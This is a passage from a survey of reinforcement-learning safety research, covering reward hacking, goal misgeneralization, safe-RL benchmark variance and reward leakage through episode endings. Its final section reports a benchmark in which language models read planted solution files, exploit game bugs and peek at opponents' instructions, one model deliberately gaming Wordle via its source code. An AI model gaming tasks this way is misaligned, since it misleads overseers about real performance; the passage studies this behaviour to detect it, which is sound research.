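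An older defense penalizes a policy for differing from a trusted one. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether any penalty strength would rank the best policy above both the hacking policy and the trusted one. No penalty strength did so for any seed in a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy.

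### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. It used altered games from Procgen, OpenAI's collection of randomly generated arcade games, which is not Farama software.

In CoinRun, the agent crosses a level full of obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent scored low on the reward it was trained on, which distinguishes this failure from reward hacking, where the policy scores high on that reward.

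"Go right" is an inference from the agent's behavior, and "go to the end wall" would fit the same runs. To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through, which supports "go right".

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. That raised the question of how rare such levels can be before the agent learns the wrong goal.

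### How many mazes must separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in custom gridworlds that resemble Minigrid but don't use it. They are written in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing.

In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner require the same route. In the rest, the cheese is elsewhere, and a mouse that goes to the corner usually gets no reward. The researchers varied the share of these mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the policies only on mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

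Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose that 1% of the mazes separate the goals and that total reward in a maze runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop at this policy. The same policy fails almost everywhere if nearly every maze separates the goals after deployment. The theorem shows that ordinary training could produce such a policy, but not that it will.

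The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, in which an adversary chooses the mazes where expected regret is highest and the agent trains to reduce it. Regret is the best possible reward in a maze minus the reward the policy earns there. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it is no longer a good strategy.

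A policy that takes the best route in every maze has zero regret, so zero is the lowest possible worst-case regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε can lose at most ε on any mix of mazes, including the mix it meets in deployment. The proof assumes that the policy sees the whole maze, that the adversary can choose any maze, and that the reward is still correct in unusual mazes. The last assumption excludes reward hacking, so this method and MCVL address different failures.

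The experiments roughly followed the theory. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to pursue the cheese reliably only when about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. The threshold was also near 10% in Keys and Chests, where the agent collects keys to open chests. In a third environment, where the proxy goal is a dish that usually sits with the cheese, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method trained the mouse to pursue the cheese reliably when 1% of the mazes separated the goals.

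A practical adversary has to find difficult mazes and estimate the regret in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such adversaries. The simpler one samples mazes from the training mix and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those mazes. When the researchers used exact regret, computed by solving each maze, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of separating mazes they tested. When the training mix contained no separating mazes, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some.

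Nobody can compute exact regret outside small gridworlds, so the realistic version estimates the best possible reward in a level as the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key works well, but test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. If the agent has never opened all three chests in a level of the second kind, the estimate of the best possible reward is too low, and the estimated regret is small where the true regret is large. The adversary then selects too few of the levels that would correct the agent.

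### Asking for help in Minigrid

If the designer can't produce any training level that separates the goals, the agent could instead ask for help after deployment. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench to study when an agent should hand over control. Three of its 19 environments run on Farama's Minigrid package through the Gymnasium interface. The rest come from Procgen and from CLIPort, a set of robot manipulation tasks.

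The agent, called the novice, trains on an easy version of a task and is tested on a harder one. In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with training on a 5×5 grid and testing on an 8×8 grid. In LavaGap, it must get past lava on a larger map than it trained on. An expert trained on the harder version is available at test time. A wrapper replaces the usual actions with a choice between letting the novice act and letting the expert act.

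Each step the expert takes carries a penalty equal to a fraction of the average reward per step. At the largest penalty, letting the expert take every step earns about zero reward. Danesh and colleagues repeat the test with several penalties and combine the results into one score.

The novice never interacts with the expert during training, which makes it hard to choose a rule for when to ask for help. The researchers therefore simulate the interaction on the easy levels, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained novice as the expert. They choose the rule that performs best in this simulation.

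The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking the expert for help at random, with a probability tuned before testing, beat more sophisticated rules in several. Some of the best results were in Minigrid. In DoorKey, one rule matched an oracle, which is a policy trained with access to both the expert and the test environment. The rule calls the expert when the novice only weakly prefers its top action. Two methods came close to the oracle in LavaGap. On a robot packing task, by contrast, the best non-oracle method scored 0.73, while the weakest oracle scored 0.83.

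These Minigrid tests mostly measure whether the novice detects that a task is beyond its skill. Unlike the cheese mazes, the larger maps don't put two goals in conflict. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner may head there without showing any uncertainty, and a rule that calls the expert only when the mouse shows signs of uncertainty would then never do so.

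## How the choice of environment affects what safety studies find

### One algorithm in three libraries

The same algorithm can look safe in one library and unsafe in another. Safety-Gymnasium's developers ran CPO on PointGoal1 in three libraries: their own SafePO, which produced the PointGoal1 results given earlier; Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI wrote to accompany Safety Gym; and RL-Safety-Algorithms, an independent collection. CPO picks each new policy from those it predicts will meet the cost limit. The table covers CPO and the two Lagrangian methods. It gives reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's reward and cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, so any cost above 1 breaks the limit.

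| Library | CPO reward | CPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.81 | 1.99 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.28 | 2.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 | – | – |

CPO slightly exceeds the cost limit in SafePO. In OpenAI's library, it earns about the same reward, but its cost is nearly twice the limit. In RL-Safety-Algorithms, its cost is again nearly twice the limit, and it earns about a third as much reward. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit in SafePO, but in OpenAI's library it stays well under the limit and earns more reward.

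The developers published these figures to show that SafePO is correct, and they checked its code line by line against established libraries. The PPO-Lagrangian result doesn't make SafePO look good, which makes the comparison more credible. But the developers don't trace the gaps to particular lines of code or settings.

A shared interface can't close such gaps. Gymnasium specifies how a program calls an environment and what the environment returns. Towers and colleagues also describe standard ways to run many copies of an environment at once and reset them automatically. The training library determines the rest, including the size of the neural network, the scaling of observations and the number of steps between updates.

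The interface also doesn't guarantee that values match their names. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists bugs fixed in version 5 of the robot tasks. Earlier code gave a bonus for being "healthy" even on steps when the robot was unhealthy, and one penalty for contact forces was always zero. An entry in `info` meant for the control-effort penalty sometimes held the contact penalty instead. A safety study that used this entry as its cost signal would have measured the wrong quantity, with no error message.

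### Speed, seeds and settings

Researchers can average out chance by repeating a training run with different seeds, but this takes a long time on a slow simulator. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs constrained robot tasks on graphics processors. It uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo written in JAX, and does not use Gymnasium. Its navigation and velocity tasks are derived from Safety-Gymnasium's, and it adds new ones, such as walking under a low ceiling. Each of its eight tasks has three difficulty levels.

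On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium was faster than CRAX with few parallel environments but peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on one task and around a million on two others, or 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one GPU. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly a year.

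They used the extra speed to measure how much results vary by chance, training eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of every task. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true average about 95% of the time. The intervals extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. If a method averages 50 points over three seeds, its true average is therefore plausibly between about 30 and 70.

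Adding more seeds after that helped less, and some tasks needed more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and 30% on Point Push. Results from a small sample can also look more certain than they are. On Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

Safety-Gymnasium's comparison of libraries used three seeds. If each figure could be off by 40%, the difference between CPO's costs of 1.10 and 1.99 might be due to chance, but its rewards of 0.78 and 0.28 would still differ. In CRAX, results varied less on Point Goal than on most tasks, so the difference in cost may well be real too.

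A single setting can also change which method performs best. PPO's clip setting limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an action. At 0.3, the default in CRAX, an update gains nothing more once a favored action becomes 1.3 times as likely as before. At that default, three PPO-based methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, scored 25 to 34 points on Point Push, while FOCOPS, a constrained method that doesn't use the setting, scored about 50. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip setting to 0.1, all three PPO-based methods scored 81 or 82 points, with costs within one point of the limit. Tuning FOCOPS's own safety settings raised its score only to 71.

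The default came from Brax, another simulator, whose developers had tuned it for walking without constraints. The test used only three seeds per setting, on a task where three seeds had already given misleading results. But all three methods improved by about 50 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Results also differ between the two benchmarks. On Safety-Gymnasium's Humanoid velocity task, FOCOPS earned 71% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian 72%, and both met the cost limit. On CRAX's version, both also met the limit, but FOCOPS earned only 4% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian 45%. The simulator, the code and the settings all differ, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

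Tomilin and colleagues closely checked one task, Ant velocity, by training PPO-Lagrangian on it in both benchmarks. In both, reward leveled off near 3,000 and cost stayed near the limit, though training in CRAX reached those levels in about half as many steps. They deliberately made other shared tasks harder, so scores on those tasks are not comparable between the benchmarks.

### What counts as safe, and what the agent sees

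CRAX counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. By this rule, PPO with a PID controller was safe on all eight level 1 tasks but only four of the eight level 2 tasks. Its four failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, but the rule puts them in the same category as unconstrained PPO's cost of 1,245 on the level 2 Humanoid velocity task. Even unconstrained PPO stayed under the limit on two level 1 tasks, so those tasks can't show whether a constraint works.

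No method was best on every task and level. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 96% of tasks across the three levels but often earned little reward. P3O, which raises its penalty when the cost is too high, was safe on 71%, but it had the highest reward of any safe policy on eight of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method.

These results come from agents that receive precise numbers, such as joint positions and simulated distance readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four algorithms on 64-by-64-pixel camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of them learned a meaningful policy. On the other three, every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with the numbers, and even less with a camera outside the robot. The constrained methods gave up reward without reliably meeting the limit. Since unconstrained PPO also failed on the five tasks, much of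 the difficulty is learning from images at all. Even so, a method that appears safe when tested with distance sensors may not be safe with a camera.

### Endings that give away the reward

In reward learning and imitation learning, an agent has to use people's demonstrations, or their choices between pairs of runs, to infer what they want. The researcher hides the true reward from the agent and uses it only to score the result, so the test is invalid if the environment reveals the reward in some other way.

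The condition that ends an episode can show an agent the goal of a task, even if the agent has learned nothing from people. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent that treats every step as worth +1 learns to balance the pole because longer episodes give it a higher total. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent that treats every step as worth −1 has a reason to get there quickly. The developers of imitation, a library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, point out that an agent can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

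*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) presents environments designed to prevent such leaks. The seals project comes from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, not Farama, and later moved from the Gym interface to Gymnasium. Its "renovated" versions of standard robot tasks remove clues such as informative episode endings and scores that appear in the observation. One wrapper, `AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper`, keeps the agent in a final state when the original episode would have ended (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2020). With episodes of equal length, the agent has to learn from people whether that final state is good or bad.

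*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolated the problem in two tiny tasks. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. The paper tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's and rewards the agent for behavior that the network classifies as the expert's.

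Averaged over 15 seeds, two implementations matched the expert when each step was worth +1 but did worse than random actions when each step was worth −1. The third succeeded at −1 and failed at +1. Testing only on CartPole would probably favor the two that prolong episodes, while testing only on MountainCar would favor the one that ends them.

Removing an algorithm's bias toward long or short episodes doesn't stop episode endings from leaking information about the reward. The imitation developers argue that it only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally well. By default, their library raises an error if a user trains GAIL on episodes of varying length. They allow exceptions, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if it falls over, because the robot can learn from the ending to stay upright but not how to solve the cube.

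### Tasks without a built-in score

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, object more broadly to testing these methods on benchmarks with built-in rewards. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even an agent driven only by curiosity can score well. On Hopper, a one-legged robot task, GAIL with a constant reward earned 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright was enough. Shah and colleagues argue that such benchmarks misrepresent tasks whose goals are hard to specify, because the benchmark's environment itself contains clues to the goal.

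BASALT provides Gym environments with no reward function. They run on MineRL, a Minecraft platform developed outside Farama. Participants receive a short English description of each of four tasks: find a cave, create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen and lure two animals into it, or build a village-style house without damaging the village. In the cave task, according to MineRL, the agent must end the episode itself once it is inside a cave, so the environment doesn't reveal that it has found one by ending the episode.

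People watch videos of two agents and choose the one that did the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turns these choices into scores. The organizers standardize the scores for each task and average them over the four tasks.

Participants in *BASALT* may write their own reward functions, but they can't use hidden information from the simulator to compute them. In an online discussion, an organizer justified allowing handwritten rewards by arguing that if rewards are as hard to specify as safety researchers claim, participants who write their own should still fail. A commenter doubted that the tasks were hard enough and suggested that handwritten rules might make a waterfall. The organizer accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely without a lot of work.

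The three winning teams in the first BASALT competition used very different methods but performed similarly overall, according to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their methods did well on different tasks, so a contest with only one task could have produced a different ranking. The competition attracted fewer participants than MineRL Diamond, its sister contest with built-in rewards.

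Built-in scores have the practical advantage that researchers can use them to simulate human feedback. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues argue that real human input is prohibitively expensive when researchers need to evaluate candidate algorithms quickly, so their benchmark for learning from preferences uses simulated teachers. They reject as unrealistic a teacher that always prefers the run with the higher true reward. Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote *B-Pref*, also helped organize BASALT.

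Shah and colleagues concede that rerunning a human evaluation won't give exactly the same scores, though they expect similar ones. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since CRAX's test of seeds alone took 1,280 training runs, far more than most groups could pay people to judge. This is a good reason to develop and debug algorithms with built-in scores. But a high built-in score is weak evidence that a method can learn a goal nobody knows how to write down, especially if the environment reveals that goal.

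### Planted exploits for language models

Language models that can use tools may find exploits the designer never considered, and someone then has to read through the models' actions to detect them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made detection automatic in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the exploits themselves. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, appeared in May and follows the Gymnasium API, but its games come from TextArena, a separate collection of text games.

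A wrapper adds a simulated file system to each game. The model can play as usual or use commands to list, read, move and write files. The designers place something the model could exploit among the ordinary files. The wrapper checks every action against a fixed rule and records any hack. The game's reward function stays the same.

| Planted exploit | Action that counts as a hack | Average hack rate |
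|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | Reading it | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Using it | 34.8% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% |
| File whose text the opponent will see | Writing to it | 3.8% |

Each of 12 models played five series of three games in every environment. A series counted as hacked if the model used an exploit at least once. Hack rates averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The oldest model, OpenAI's o3, dates from April 2025, and several others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, date from early 2026. Newer models have since surpassed all 12.

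The mix of exploits affects both the average hack rate and the ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest hack rate for bugs, at 8%, and the highest for writing to the opponent's file, at 31.4%. The samples are also small. Only five games have a planted bug, so each model's hack rate for bugs comes from about 25 series. With that sample size, a rate of 36% has a standard error of roughly ten percentage points.

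Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three games for five of the models. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. In a two-guess game of Wordle, one model read the source code, noticed that the program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word, and decided to use this to find the answer.

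Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution file every time when the instructions revealed its location, but never when they had to find it themselves. The hack rate therefore depends on where the designers hide the file as well as on the model. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but didn't eliminate them.

A recorded hack isn't always an attempt to cheat. The instructions give the model access to the file system and, in Wordle, don't forbid it to read other files, so the model may open the solution file out of curiosity. In the Tower of Hanoi, the planted bug accepts illegal moves, which a weak player might make by mistake. Roth and colleagues argue that many hacks are deliberate, because some models described their plan as cheating and models that hacked once usually did so again in later games.

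The researchers can count only the exploits they know about, as with the bonuses planted in the robot tasks used to test MCVL. The method assumes that the original game has no bugs of its own. If a model won through a flaw in TextArena's own code, the wrapper would record the win as fair.
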